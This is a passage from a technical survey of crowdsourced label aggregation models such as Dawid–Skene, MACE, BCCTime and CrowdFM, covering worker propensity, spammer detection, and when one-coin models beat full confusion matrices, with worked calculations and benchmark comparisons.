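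The shared distribution s suits workers who are careless in the same way. If half of them always answer 1 and the other half always answer 2, s will be estimated near (0.5, 0.5). Twenty answers of 2 from one worker are then about a million times more likely under a confusion matrix with (0, 1) in both rows than under s. The fitted model will therefore tend to treat this worker as trying hard but having no skill. This doesn't harm the inferred labels, because such a matrix gives the worker's votes no weight, but a requester looking for low propensities would miss this worker.

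### Adding the time spent on each item

Venanzi and colleagues' full model, BCCTime, also uses the time a worker took over each label, which marketplaces usually record, as evidence of effort that doesn't depend on whether the label is right. Every item has an unknown lower and upper time limit. All valid attempts fall between them, so a label given outside these limits must come from s. If half of a worker's labels fall outside the limits, ψ can't be much above 0.5, and the fit uses only the other half to estimate π.

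The best working time varies between items, so each item needs its own window. On the entity-linking tasks, US workers' labels were most accurate when they took between 80 and 1,500 seconds, and Indian workers' between 80 and 600. But for an easy link, between "Switzerland" and its encyclopedia page, Indian workers' most accurate labels took only 5 to 20 seconds. Venanzi and colleagues examined 13 relevant links with more than ten labels each, and found that slower answers were clearly better on three and clearly worse on two.

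The windows are harder to estimate than the paper suggests. A label inside the window has probability ψπ + (1 − ψ)s, while one outside it has only (1 − ψ)s. Because the model doesn't specify a distribution of times for careless answers, widening a window can only raise the likelihood. Only the priors, which center the limits on 10 and 50 seconds, keep the windows narrow. The paper reports upper limits of around 10 seconds for the US workers and 40 for the Indian workers and describes them as realistic. A limit of 10 seconds is hard to reconcile with the finding that US labels were best after 80 seconds. A model that included a distribution of times for careless answers could learn narrow windows from the data.

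The likelihood formula in the BCCTime paper uses ψ as an exponent, π^ψ s^(1 − ψ), but the model the paper describes requires the weighted sum, ψπ + (1 − ψ)s. Taken literally, the printed formula gives probability zero to any label from outside the window, even if the worker hardly ever tries.

In pairwise comparisons, where a worker says which of two things is better, position on the screen can play the same role as time. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, FactorBT, by Bugakova and colleagues. In FactorBT, a worker reports a real preference with some probability and otherwise reacts to irrelevant features, such as which option is on the left. If the positions vary, a habit of choosing the left-hand option shows up whatever the options are.

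Shejole and colleagues' own model leaves out such features. It gives each option a reward r and each worker a competence β, and the log-odds of preferring one option to another are β times the difference in rewards. A worker with competence 0 clicks at random. Again the labels determine only the product of the two quantities, because doubling all the rewards and halving all the competences leaves the log-odds unchanged. But this factor is the same for the whole data set, so one can still compare workers, whereas in BCCPropensity each worker's ψ is ambiguous separately.

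### How tightly the prior holds the propensity

The labels provide so little information about ψ that its prior matters a great deal. Venanzi and colleagues use a Beta distribution (the two-class case of the Dirichlet) with pseudo-counts of 0.7N valid and 0.3N invalid attempts, where N is the number of items in the whole data set. The class shares and s have uniform priors, and the confusion matrices start with a diagonal of 0.6 or 0.7 (the paper gives both figures).

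For the 2,040 entity links, the prior on ψ amounts to 1,428 valid attempts and 612 invalid ones, all imaginary. Its standard deviation is about one percentage point. Even if we knew that all 448 labels from the average Indian worker were careless, the estimated propensity would fall only from 70% to

1,428 / (2,040 + 448) = 57%.

For the average US worker, with 165 labels, the estimate would fall to 65%. Adding items doesn't solve this problem, because the prior grows with the number of items. A worker who labels all N items without reading any of them still gets an estimate of 0.7N/2N, or 35%.

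Venanzi and colleagues count a worker as having low propensity if ψ is 0.5 or less. Under the prior as printed, a worker must give at least 0.4N labels, all of them careless, to meet this threshold.

| Label set | Workers with low propensity | Careless labels needed for ψ ≤ 0.5 | Average labels per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity linking, workers in the US | 6.8% | 816 | 165 |
| Entity linking, workers in India | 30% | 816 | 448 |
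| Weather tweets, second collection | 2.7% | 120 | 55 |

(For India the paper reports that 60% of workers have high propensity and 30% low, which leaves 10% unexplained.)

The shares for the tweets and the US workers are possible if a few people did much of the work carelessly. In the US, five low-propensity workers would have to have given at least 4,080 careless labels, a third of the total. The Indian share is much less plausible, because eight of the 25 workers would have to have given 6,528 careless labels, 58% of the total, and the model would have to assign each of those labels a probability of 1 of being careless. The program that produced the results may have used a weaker prior than the paper describes, perhaps with N as the number of items the worker had labeled. Either way, these percentages are not reliable estimates of how many people weren't trying.

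A tight prior on ψ may also be useful because it caps the influence of workers who look perfect after a few labels. If ψ stays near 0.7 and s is (0.2, 0.8), a worker's accuracy in the averaged matrix can't exceed 76% on class 1 or 94% on class 2, and no entry can reach zero. BCCPropensity ranked the entity links more accurately than plain BCC, and some of that gain could come from this cap instead of from detecting careless workers.

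### MACE: a worker who tries is always right

A stricter assumption removes most of the ambiguity. In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) assume that workers who try always give the true label, while those who don't try draw a label from their own distribution over labels, s_w. They know this assumption is false, but make it because a model with many parameters and no known answers can fit coincidences in the labels as if they were real patterns. Paun and colleagues think MACE may be the annotation model that researchers have applied most widely to language data.

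In MACE, π is a matrix with ones on the diagonal, so the averaged matrix is

M_w(k, k) = ψ_w + (1 − ψ_w) s_w(k), and M_w(k, l) = (1 − ψ_w) s_w(l) for a wrong label l.

If careless answers are uniform, every diagonal entry is the same and so is every other entry. This is the one-coin model, with accuracy

p = ψ + (1 − ψ)/K.

An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a propensity of 0.6 with two classes and 0.75 with five, because a careless answer is less often right when there are more classes. Rearranging the formula gives Kp − 1 = (K − 1)ψ, so the voting weight Li and Yu proposed is proportional to the worker's propensity. The one-coin model is slightly more general because it also allows accuracies below 1/K, which would need a negative ψ.

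When careless answers aren't uniform, MACE has K free numbers per worker, ψ and the K − 1 of s_w. With five classes that is 5 numbers, compared with 20 for a full confusion matrix. The extra numbers affect how much each vote counts. A vote for class l multiplies the odds of that class against any other by

1 + ψ / [(1 − ψ) s_w(l)].

For a worker with ψ = 0.5 and s_w = (0.2, 0.8), a vote of 1 multiplies the odds that the true label is 1 by 6, while a vote of 2 multiplies the odds that it is 2 by only 2.25, because the worker often answers 2 without looking at the item.

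MACE can't describe mistakes that depend on the true class, such as anesthetist 2's habit of rating patients one grade too high. In MACE, wrong answers have the same proportions whatever the truth is.

With two classes, MACE is equivalent to the two-coin model, again except for workers who are worse than chance. If a and b are the worker's accuracies on the two classes, then MACE's propensity is ψ = a + b − 1. The worker in the first example has a = 0.55 and b = 0.85, so ψ is 0.4 although the worker tries half the time. The difference of 0.1 comes from mistakes the worker makes while trying. MACE can't represent such mistakes, so it counts part of this worker's effort as spam. ψ is better read as a measure of how informative the worker is, since a low value doesn't necessarily mean the worker is lazy.

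Hovy and colleagues fit MACE by EM from 100 random starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. They also offer a variational version with priors. Its prior on ψ has pseudo-counts of 0.5 and 0.5, which make values near 0 or 1 more likely, because they assume that hardly anyone tries "a little". Under this prior, one attempt known to be valid raises the estimate of ψ from 50% to 75%. Under Venanzi and colleagues' prior for the entity links, the same attempt would raise it from 70% to 70.01%.

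The prior on s_w is much stronger, with a pseudo-count of 10 for every class. In a five-class task, if a worker's 20 careless labels are all for the first class, the estimate for that class is 30/70, or 43%. The variational version therefore stays close to the one-coin model for workers with few labels.

The priors made the propensities more useful for ranking workers. On three language tasks, the correlation between a worker's ψ and their real accuracy was 0.87, 0.88 and 0.44 with EM, and between 0.90 and 0.91 with the priors. The 0.44 comes from a task on which almost every worker was nearly always right. But in simulations where most workers were bad, the version with priors did worse than EM.

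### Scoring workers by how much their labels depend on the truth

A spammer, in the statistical sense, is a worker whose labels don't depend on the true label. All the rows of their confusion matrix are then identical, whether they guess evenly or always give the same answer. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, turn this definition into a score. For two classes it is

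S = (a + b − 1)²,

and for K classes it is the sum of squared differences between every pair of rows, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

S = Σ_{c<d} Σ_l [π(c, l) − π(d, l)]² / [K(K − 1)].

A spammer scores 0 and a perfect worker scores 1. A worker who is wrong 90% of the time on both classes scores 0.64, the same as one who is right 90% of the time, because a model can reverse the first worker's votes.

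The score can differ sharply from accuracy. About 78% of the entity links are irrelevant, so a worker who answered "irrelevant" to everything would be right 78% of the time and score 0. Venanzi and colleagues report that labels from the US crowd were right 77% of the time on average, and labels from the Indian crowd 68%. Ranking workers by accuracy would put this spammer above the average of either crowd.

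The score also doesn't require separating effort from skill. Since s cancels when we subtract rows, the score of the averaged matrix is ψ² times the score of π. The example worker's π scores 0.64, and their averaged matrix scores 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16. In MACE the score is ψ². Labels determine the score even when they can't determine ψ, so it is a sound basis for deciding whose labels are worth buying. It can't justify refusing to pay someone for not trying, because a worker who always tries and is 70% accurate on both classes also scores 0.16.

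Squaring makes the score misleading for workers with few labels. A worker who labels four items of each class by flipping a coin scores 0.125 on average, almost as high as the example worker. Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, deal with this by recomputing the score on 100 resampled versions of the data and ranking workers by the lower end of the 95% interval.

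Their 2012 paper goes further with an algorithm, SpEM, that removes spammers during the fit. It gives each worker's a and b a prior proportional to exp[−λ(a + b − 1)²/2], which pulls the estimates toward those of a spammer. The algorithm estimates a separate λ for each worker from the data. λ shrinks for good workers, so the pull disappears, and grows for spammers. Once a worker's λ passes a threshold, the algorithm drops that worker.

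In a simulation with 5 good workers, 100 spammers and 100 items, SpEM caught almost 90% of the spammers. The ordinary Dawid–Skene algorithm caught about 40% when Raykar and Yu flagged everyone whose estimated a + b − 1 was within 0.05 of zero. That threshold largely explains the gap, because with 50 items in each class, the estimate for a coin-flipper has a standard error of 0.10 and would fall within 0.05 of zero only 38% of the time even if the true labels were known. SpEM's inferred labels were only slightly better, since the Dawid–Skene model already gives spammers little weight. The main benefit of removing spammers is that the requester can stop paying them.

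### What real spammers look like

Most tests of these methods use simulated spammers. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 data sets and found only two that were available and identified real spammers. In one, 123 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations, and 19 of them had failed quality checks. The other is a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 known spammers, about their experiences.

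Most of the spammers gave answers with much the same statistical pattern as everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. This favors MACE's personal spam distribution over a shared one, and MACE did identify many of the repeaters in the safety ratings. Fleisig and colleagues also tried removing the workers with the lowest MACE scores. In the safety ratings, they classified more workers correctly this way than by removing nobody, but only while they removed fewer than 10% of workers. In the survey, removing nobody was at least as accurate. Once they removed more than about 5% of workers, the average answers began to move away from those of the genuine workers.

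Part of the trouble is that workers in both data sets gave opinions, so there may be no true label. A genuine worker with an unusual view disagrees with the consensus just as a careless one does. The same methods should do better on factual tasks, but we can't tell by how much from Fleisig and colleagues' data.

### The other meaning of propensity

In data programming, the approach behind the Snorkel software, "propensity" instead means the probability that a source gives an item any label at all. The sources are mostly short programs, called labeling functions, which label the items they apply to and skip the rest. If a function labels a tweet "positive" whenever it contains the word "sunny", and 2% of tweets contain that word, the function's propensity is 2%, however accurate it is. A worker who clicks through every item without reading has a propensity of 100% in this sense and 0% in Venanzi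 and colleagues' sense.

Snorkel's kind of propensity is easy to estimate by counting the items a source skips. If a source is equally likely to skip items of every class, a skip multiplies the probability of each class by the same factor and has no effect on the inferred label, so the Dawid–Skene likelihood can leave missing labels out. The "sunny" rule breaks this condition. If it applies to 40% of positive tweets and 1% of the others, a skip multiplies the odds that a tweet is positive by 0.60/0.99, or about 0.61. One can use this evidence by treating "no label" as an extra answer with its own column in the source's confusion matrix.

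## When fewer parameters give better labels: the calculation

A full confusion matrix can describe any worker whose error rates depend only on the true class. The one-coin model, which gives each worker a single accuracy, is less flexible but sometimes leads to better labels because the two models make different kinds of error. If a worker's accuracy varies by class, the one-coin model has a bias, a fixed error that remains however many labels the worker supplies. The full matrix doesn't have this bias, but it estimates each entry from few labels, so its estimates scatter around the true values. This scatter, or variance, shrinks as labels accumulate.

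The average squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. The simpler model does better when there are few labels, because variance is then the larger part, and the richer model does better once there are enough labels for bias to be larger. For two classes, the number of labels at which the two models have equal error can be worked out by hand.

### Three positives out of thirty

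Suppose a worker who is 80% accurate on both classes labels 30 items, of which 3 are positive, and we know the true labels. A proportion p measured on n items has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n], which gives:

- accuracy on the positives: √(0.8 × 0.2 / 3) = 0.23
- overall accuracy: √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.07

With three positives, the estimated accuracy for that class can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and it comes out at 100% about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). Estimating a separate accuracy for each class only adds error here, because this worker is equally accurate on both.

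The theory of Zhang and colleagues shows the same contrast. Their error bound for a one-coin accuracy doesn't depend on the class shares, but their guarantee for the full matrix requires a number of items that grows with the inverse square of the rarest class's share. If that share falls from 20% to 2%, this factor alone multiplies the required number of items by a hundred.

### Two vote weights or one

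Suppose a worker is 60% accurate on class 1 and 90% accurate on class 2, and the classes are equally common. A vote of 1 multiplies the odds of class 1 by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and a vote of 2 multiplies the odds of class 2 by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. The correct weights are the logarithms, 1.79 and 0.81. The one-coin model uses only the worker's overall accuracy, 75%, so it gives both votes a weight of log 3, or 1.10.

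The variance of an estimated weight follows from the delta method, which treats a curve as a straight line over small distances. A small error e in an estimated proportion p changes log p by about e/p, so the variance of the logarithm is the variance of the proportion divided by p². If the worker labels n items, about n/2 belong to each class, and the variances are:

- two coins, vote of 1: (2/n)(0.4/0.6 + 0.9/0.1) = 19.3/n
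- two coins, vote of 2: (2/n)(0.1/0.9 + 0.6/0.4) = 3.2/n
- one coin, either vote: 1/(0.75 × 0.25 × n) = 5.3/n

| | Vote of 1 | Vote of 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the worker gives this vote | 35% | 65% | |
| Squared bias of the one-coin weight | 0.480 | 0.083 | 0.222 |
| Variance of the one-coin weight, times n | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Variance of the two-coin weight, times n | 19.33 | 3.22 | 8.86 |

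The averages count each vote as often as it occurs. The two models break even when

0.222 + 5.33/n = 8.86/n, or n = 3.53/0.222 = 16.

For a worker with accuracies of 70% and 80%, the correct weights are 1.25 and 0.98, and the one-coin model still gives 1.10. The average squared bias is 0.0183, and the two-coin variance is 6.83/n. The break-even point is therefore (6.83 − 5.33)/0.0183, or about 82 labels. If exactly half the items belong to each class, instead of about half, the single accuracy is slightly easier to estimate, and the two break-even points become 19 and 85 labels.

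| Labels from the worker | 60% and 90%: one coin | 60% and 90%: two coins | 70% and 80%: one coin | 70% and 80%: two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The entries are average squared errors of the weight. For the more even worker, the choice of model makes little difference with about 50 or more labels. For the uneven worker, the single-accuracy model does relatively worse as the number of labels grows.

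### How rough these numbers are

The delta method is unreliable at small counts. Sixteen labels include about eight items of class 2, and a worker who is 90% accurate on them gets all eight right 43% of the time. The estimated error rate is then zero, which gives a vote of 1 infinite weight. The single accuracy estimate produces an infinite weight only 1% of the time. Without a prior, the real break-even point for this worker is probably above 16 labels.

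*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) studies this set-up, in which each expert's accuracy is estimated from questions with known answers. Its guarantee for log-odds weights requires both the expected number of correct answers and the expected number of mistakes to be large. The first worker would make 0.8 mistakes on average in 16 labels on class 2, and the second would make about 8 in 82, so the second answer is more trustworthy. For small samples, the paper analyzes the weight p − ½, which for two classes is equivalent to the one Li and Yu propose. This weight can't give one outstanding expert as much influence as the log-odds weight would.

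Both calculations also assume that we know the true labels. In practice we have to use other workers' labels instead, which adds error. Bonald and Combes prove that the worst-case error in estimating two-class reliabilities depends on the three most informative workers and on the average reliability of the crowd. Both break-even points will be higher in a weak crowd.

However, a worker's preference for one label is easier to detect than their accuracy. If we know that the classes are equally common, we can detect the 60%/90% worker's preference without any true labels, because 65% of their answers are 2s. But we usually don't know the class shares either.

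### What favors each model

The one-coin model tends to do better when workers give few labels, when each worker is about equally accurate on every class, when one class is rare, or when there are many classes. The full matrix tends to do better when workers give many labels, when they strongly prefer one label, when the classes are ordered, or when particular pairs of classes are easily confused. All of these conditions follow from the same comparison of bias and variance, which also shows how much each one matters.

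When a worker's two accuracies are close, the calculation reduces to a simple rule. Two coins are better once the gap between the accuracies exceeds the standard error with which we can measure that gap. If g is the gap, p the average accuracy and r the share of one class, the break-even number of labels is

n = p(1 − p) / [r(1 − r)g²].

For accuracies of 70% and 80% on balanced classes, this gives 75 labels, close to the 82 above. For 60% and 90% it gives 8, which is too low because log-odds change steeply near 90%. The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the accuracies, so small gaps take many labels to exploit. Accuracies of 74% and 76% would take about 1,900.

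A rare class raises the requirement as well. For a gap of ten points around an accuracy of 75%, the rule gives:

| Share of the rarer class | Break-even labels per worker | Of these, labels on the rarer class |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 38 |
| 20% | 117 | 23 |
| 10% | 208 | 21 |
| 5% | 395 | 20 |
| 2% | 957 | 19 |

So for a gap of this size, having about twenty labels on the rarer class matters more than a worker's total number of labels, which can be very misleading.

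With more than two classes, it is easier to measure the loss in log probability. Let D be the average amount by which the worker's true matrix gives the observed label a higher log probability than the best one-coin matrix does. Estimating m extra parameters from n labels costs about m/(2n) on the same scale, a standard large-sample result. The full matrix therefore wins when

n > m/(2D).

For two classes with accuracies of 70% and 80%, m is 1 and D is 0.0067, which gives 75 again. With five classes, the full matrix has 20 parameters instead of 1, so m is 19. Suppose that for every class, a worker gives the correct label 70% of the time, two of the wrong labels 5% each, and the other two 10% each. D is then 0.017, and the full matrix needs about 560 labels. With twenty classes and the same D, it would need about 11,000.

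The break-even point can be much lower when the classes are ordered. Zhou and colleagues give the example of radiologists grading mammograms on a scale from "no cancer" to "malignancy", where neighboring grades are much harder to tell apart than distant ones. Suppose a worker on a five-grade scale is again 70% accurate, but gives each label two or more grades away only 1% of the time, so nearly all the errors fall on neighboring grades. D rises to 0.195 and the break-even point falls to about 49 labels. That is still only about ten labels per row of the confusion matrix, so many cells would be empty and the estimates would need a prior. The intermediate, class-conditional model would not help, because this worker is equally accurate in every class and only the spread of errors across the wrong grades is unusual.

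The number of workers per item also matters if the workers prefer the same label. For the 60%/90% worker, the one-coin model gives a vote of 1 too little weight and a vote of 2 too much, and both errors favor class 2. When three such workers label an item, these errors add up, while the random errors in their estimated weights partly cancel, so the break-even point falls from 16 labels per worker to about 6. If some workers prefer 1 and others 2, the biases partly cancel too, and the richer model has a smaller advantage.

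Real label sets fall on both sides of these thresholds. The 164 workers who answered the 800 questions about sentence pairs gave an average of 49 labels each, and Li and Yu put their average accuracy at 84%. Estimating a second accuracy would help only for workers whose two accuracies differ by more than about eleven points. The web search ratings that Zhang and colleagues use have five ordered grades and 88 labels per worker. That is above the threshold of 49 labels for errors between neighboring grades, but far below the threshold of 560 for errors with little pattern.

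The right number of parameters can also differ between workers in the same project. For *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faulty images in a data set, 933 medical crowd workers cast 496,377 yes-or-no votes. The busiest cast 15,630 and some cast only one. If the classes were balanced and accuracies were around 75%, the busiest worker would have enough votes to justify estimating a separate accuracy for each class even if the two differed by slightly less than one percentage point. For an average worker, with 532 votes, the difference would have to be about four points. Even a single overall accuracy would be mostly guesswork for a worker who cast only one vote.

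Extra parameters reduce bias only if they describe what varies, and they don't for specialists like those in Gao and Zhou's example. Li and Yu simulated a similar crowd. One group of workers was 90% accurate on one set of items and 60% on another, while the other group was 50% accurate on the first set and 70% on the second. Their iterated weighted vote, with one accuracy per worker, made fewer errors than EM. It also beat a version with log-odds weights, so some of its advantage came from its bounded weights.

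### Labels, workers and class shares

So far the comparison has been about errors in the voting weights. Most people who collect labels care more about the labels themselves, the quality of each worker, or the share of items in each class. The best model for a given dataset can depend on which of these they want to estimate.

A wrong weight harms a label only if it changes which label wins the vote. With the 90%, 60% and 60% workers from the beginning, if the estimates for the weaker two are correct, any estimate above 69% for the best worker gives the same labels as the true 90%. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the estimates are 80% for the best worker and 80% and 60% for the other two. Any two workers can then outvote the third, so the weighted vote becomes a majority vote and its accuracy drops from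 90% to 79.2%.

Bai and colleagues find that small errors in estimates of workers' accuracy barely matter, and that overestimating a worker usually does more harm than underestimating one. They also prove a fairly small upper limit on the loss from using the estimates instead of the true accuracies, provided the true accuracies average out to the estimates. Raw proportions of correct answers from a few labels don't meet this condition, since workers who got three items out of three right are not 100% accurate on average.

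In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) work out exactly when the weights make no difference, for two classes and an odd number of workers who share the same error rates. If the error rate is also the same for both classes, majority vote gives the best possible label on every item as long as that rate is below the share of the rarer class. If the error rates differ between the classes, the condition also depends on the number of workers.

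Their condition gives quite different answers for the two examples. With three 60%/90% workers and balanced classes, the correct weights let one vote of 1 outweigh two votes of 2, since 1.79 is more than 2 × 0.81. This raises accuracy from 81.0% to 83.3%. With seven or fewer 70%/80% workers, the correct weights never overturn a majority, so having more than 82 labels per worker improves the weights but not the labels. With nine workers on each item, accuracy rises by only 0.4 percentage points. If the aim is good labels, the one-coin model can therefore remain the better choice well past the break-even point for weights.

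Good labels don't guarantee good probabilities, either. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* that, across 39 sets of human labels, majority vote was underconfident and the Dawid–Skene model was overconfident.

The richer model needs fewer labels to come out ahead when the goal is to estimate the workers' accuracies. If we compare squared errors in the accuracies instead of in the weights, the break-even points fall from 16 to about 6 labels for the first worker and from 82 to about 73 for the second, because the logarithm magnifies errors in small error rates. Sometimes the goal determines the choice of model without any calculation. At the search engine where Liu and Wang worked, only one judge rated each ordinary search result, so there were no votes to combine. The company hid 48 monitoring items among the regular work to see which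 grades each judge confused. The 148 judges gave about 41 ratings each on these items, which is not much for estimating 20 parameters, but a single accuracy per judge couldn't have shown which grades the judge confused.

Class shares are where the one-coin model can do the most damage. If every worker is 60% accurate on class 1 and 90% on class 2, and half the items belong to each class, 35% of the votes are for class 1. Correcting that figure with a single accuracy of 75% means solving

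0.75s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.35,

which puts the share of class 1 at 20% when it is really 50%. Hiring more workers of the same kind doesn't change this answer. Random errors in the workers' separate matrices, on the other hand, largely average out over a big crowd, so matrices too noisy to improve individual labels may still give good class shares.

Counting the final labels isn't a safe substitute. With three of these workers per item, majority vote assigns 34% of the items to class 1, and the more accurate weighted vote assigns 60%. The average probability of class 1 would give the right share because, as Singer and colleagues prove, the probabilities are perfectly calibrated when the model and its parameters are correct.

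Liu and Wang's simulation, with true class shares of 5%, 15% and 80%, shows the same problem. Majority vote estimated the shares at about 10%, 15% and 75% regardless of the number of items. A single confusion matrix shared by all three judges also missed the true shares, even with 3,000 items, because the judges were too different. With enough data, the Dawid–Skene model and HybridConfusion recovered the exact shares.

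### What a prior changes

With a prior centered on the worker's own one-coin matrix and worth S imaginary labels, n real labels move the estimate a fraction n/(n + S) of the way from one coin to two. Write d² for the squared bias of the one-coin weight and v/n for the extra variance of the two-coin weight. The compromise has a squared bias of d²S²/(n + S)² and an extra variance of roughly vn/(n + S)². Together these are smaller than d² when

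n > v/d² − 2S.

Without a prior, the break-even point is v/d². A prior worth 20 labels lowers it by 40, from 82 to about 42 for the 70%/80% worker. The prior hardly matters for the 74%/76% worker, whose break-even point falls only from about 1,900 to 1,860.

The best value of S is v/d², with which the compromise beats both models at every n. That is 16 imaginary labels for the 60%/90% worker, 82 for the 70%/80% worker and 1,900 for the 74%/76% worker. Choosing S correctly therefore requires knowing the gap between the worker's two accuracies, which is what the labels are collected to estimate. A prior of 82 imaginary labels is ideal for the second worker but too strong for the first, for whom the plain two-coin estimates are more accurate after roughly 30 real labels.

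A hierarchical model can learn the typical gap from the whole crowd and set the prior's strength to match, but unusual workers still get a prior that suits the others better. Berend and Kontorovich point out that when experts' accuracies are unknown, no decision rule is best for every possible set of accuracies. Given a prior on the accuracies, however, a simple Bayesian rule is provably optimal on average over that prior.

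## What comparisons on real labels have found

The break-even calculations assume that every worker has fixed error rates and that we estimate those rates from known true labels. Comparisons on real labels drop both assumptions. Researchers run several models on the same crowd labels and score the results against expert answers withheld from the models. The models' rankings differ a lot between label sets, and some of the published numbers are hard to believe.

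### Entity links

One result in favor of the one-coin model comes from Venanzi and colleagues, who tested several models on the 2,040 entity links that both the US and the Indian crowd had labeled. Because 78% of these links are irrelevant, a method that rejected every link would be 78% accurate. Venanzi and colleagues therefore used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method scores a random relevant link above a random irrelevant one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

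| Method | US workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | 0.210 | 0.308 |
| Majority vote | 0.382 | 0.386 |
| BCC | 0.642 | 0.541 |
| CommunityBCC | 0.673 | 0.554 |
| One-coin model | 0.720 | 0.626 |
| BCCPropensity | 0.774 | 0.618 |
| BCCTime | 0.780 | 0.693 |

The one-coin model's AUC is about 0.08 higher than plain BCC's on both sets. With around 450 relevant links, an AUC in this range has a standard error of about 0.015, so the gap is too large to be explained by which links were in the set. Grouping the workers into two communities closes only a small part of the gap. Venanzi and colleagues also fitted the models to smaller samples of the labels, and the one-coin model was the most accurate on sparse samples from both crowds. BCCTime has more parameters to estimate and needed more labels to outperform it.

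However, majority vote and vote shares both have AUCs below 0.5, so reversing their rankings of the links would improve them. Venanzi and colleagues attribute this to unreliable workers, but individual labels were right 77% of the time in the US and 68% in India. Majority vote labels each link yes or no, so its AUC is the average of its accuracies on the two classes. An AUC of 0.382 means the two accuracies add up to 0.76. At most 0.78 × 0.76 = 60% of the links could then have the right label, and it is hard to see how votes that are right 77% of the time would combine so badly.

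More likely, the evaluation scored these two methods by the probability of the wrong class. Reversing their scores gives majority vote an AUC of 0.618 in the US and 0.614 in India, and gives vote shares AUCs of 0.790 and 0.692. Simple vote shares would then beat the one-coin model on both sets and roughly match BCCTime, the best model in the table. Nothing in the paper confirms this guess, and the version that Venanzi and colleagues published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has the same figures. The labels are public, so recomputing the vote shares could settle the question.

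The text of the paper also does not match its table. The text reports that BCCTime and BCCPropensity had the highest AUC on both sets, 11% above the other methods in India and 8% above them in the US. In the table, the one-coin model is ahead of BCCPropensity in India by 0.009, which is well within sampling error. The two percentages match BCCTime's lead over the one-coin model, not BCCPropensity's. Modeling propensity alone appears to have helped with the US crowd and made no clear difference with the Indian one.

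Venanzi and colleagues ran the same models on the second collection of weather tweets, except for one coin, because their program for it handles only two classes. They measured average recall, the share of each class's tweets that a method labels correctly, averaged over the five classes. BCCTime scored 0.730, vote shares 0.728, majority vote 0.727 and BCC 0.705. Only five of the 300 tweets belong to the "can't tell" class, so getting one more of those right would add 0.04 to a method's score. That is more than the 0.025 between the best and worst scores, so the ranking means very little. With 20 labels on every tweet, there was probably not much left for any model to correct.

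### Averages over many label sets

Li and colleagues tested EBCC, which splits classes into subtypes to allow for correlated errors, on 17 real label sets. It had the highest average accuracy of all the methods they compared. With that many label sets, a high average is less likely to come from a lucky fit to one of them.

The same three researchers, Li and colleagues, were more pessimistic in the paper that proposed their own model, which gives each worker a single reliability. They found that majority vote does very well when items have many labels, and that most models do worse. Only their own model beat it by a statistically significant margin, so doing well on these labels didn't require a full confusion matrix for each worker.

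An earlier survey by Zheng and colleagues compared 17 methods and found the Dawid–Skene model generally reliable. Their choice of measure shows why average accuracy can mislead. Only about 12% of the product pairs match, so calling every pair "different" would be right 88% of the time but find none of the matches. Reporting only accuracy can hide this kind of failure, which separate error rates for each class might prevent.

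*Towards a Foundation Model for Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the newest broad comparison. It introduces CrowdFM, a neural network that passes information back and forth between workers and the items they labeled, and tests it on 22 real label sets. CrowdFM trains once on simulated crowds and then labels new data without refitting, while other models estimate their parameters afresh for every label set. The averages below come from PaperNotes' online summary of the paper. BWA is the single-reliability model for highly redundant labels.

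| Method | Average accuracy | Sets on which it beats majority vote | Seconds per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 81.78% | | 0.04 |
| Dawid–Skene | 83.02% | 16 of 22 | 5.24 |
| BWA | 83.31% | 17 of 22 | 0.10 |
| CrowdFM | 83.41% | 21 of 22 | 0.53 |
| EBCC | 84.08% | 17 of 22 | 2.95 |

CrowdFM's accuracy is not significantly different from that of Dawid–Skene, BWA or EBCC, but its results are more consistent across datasets. It lost to majority vote on only one dataset, by 0.08 percentage points, while Dawid–Skene failed to beat majority vote on six.

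CrowdFM was trained on simulated labels. Each worker in the simulation has one ability, and each item has a difficulty, a guessing rate and a number for how sharply it separates good workers from bad ones. When a worker gets an item wrong, the program picks one of the wrong classes at random. The training data therefore contained no workers who confuse two particular classes or prefer one label, yet CrowdFM did as well on average as a model that gives every worker a full confusion matrix. This suggests that most of the usable information about workers in these 22 datasets is in their overall ability.

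The benefit of modeling is also less even across label sets than the averages make it look. CrowdFM beat majority vote by 12.9 points on the Web set and by 9.4 on the MS set. Those two sets account for more than 60% of its total gain, and the average gain on the other 20 is about 0.7 points. Even the 3.7-point gain on the 108 bird pictures amounts to only four pictures. For a typical label set, any of these methods gives much the same labels as counting votes, but occasionally the right model makes a very large difference.

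### Sentences from research abstracts

One of those large differences appears in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a study of crowd workers and GPT-4. In the study, 415 Mechanical Turk workers sorted 3,177 sentence segments from medical abstracts into five classes: background, purpose, method, finding and other. About half the workers used a basic interface, and the rest used an advanced one with a color-coded overview and a time lock that stopped them from rushing. Each group gave every segment 20 labels, and a biomedical expert supplied the reference answers.

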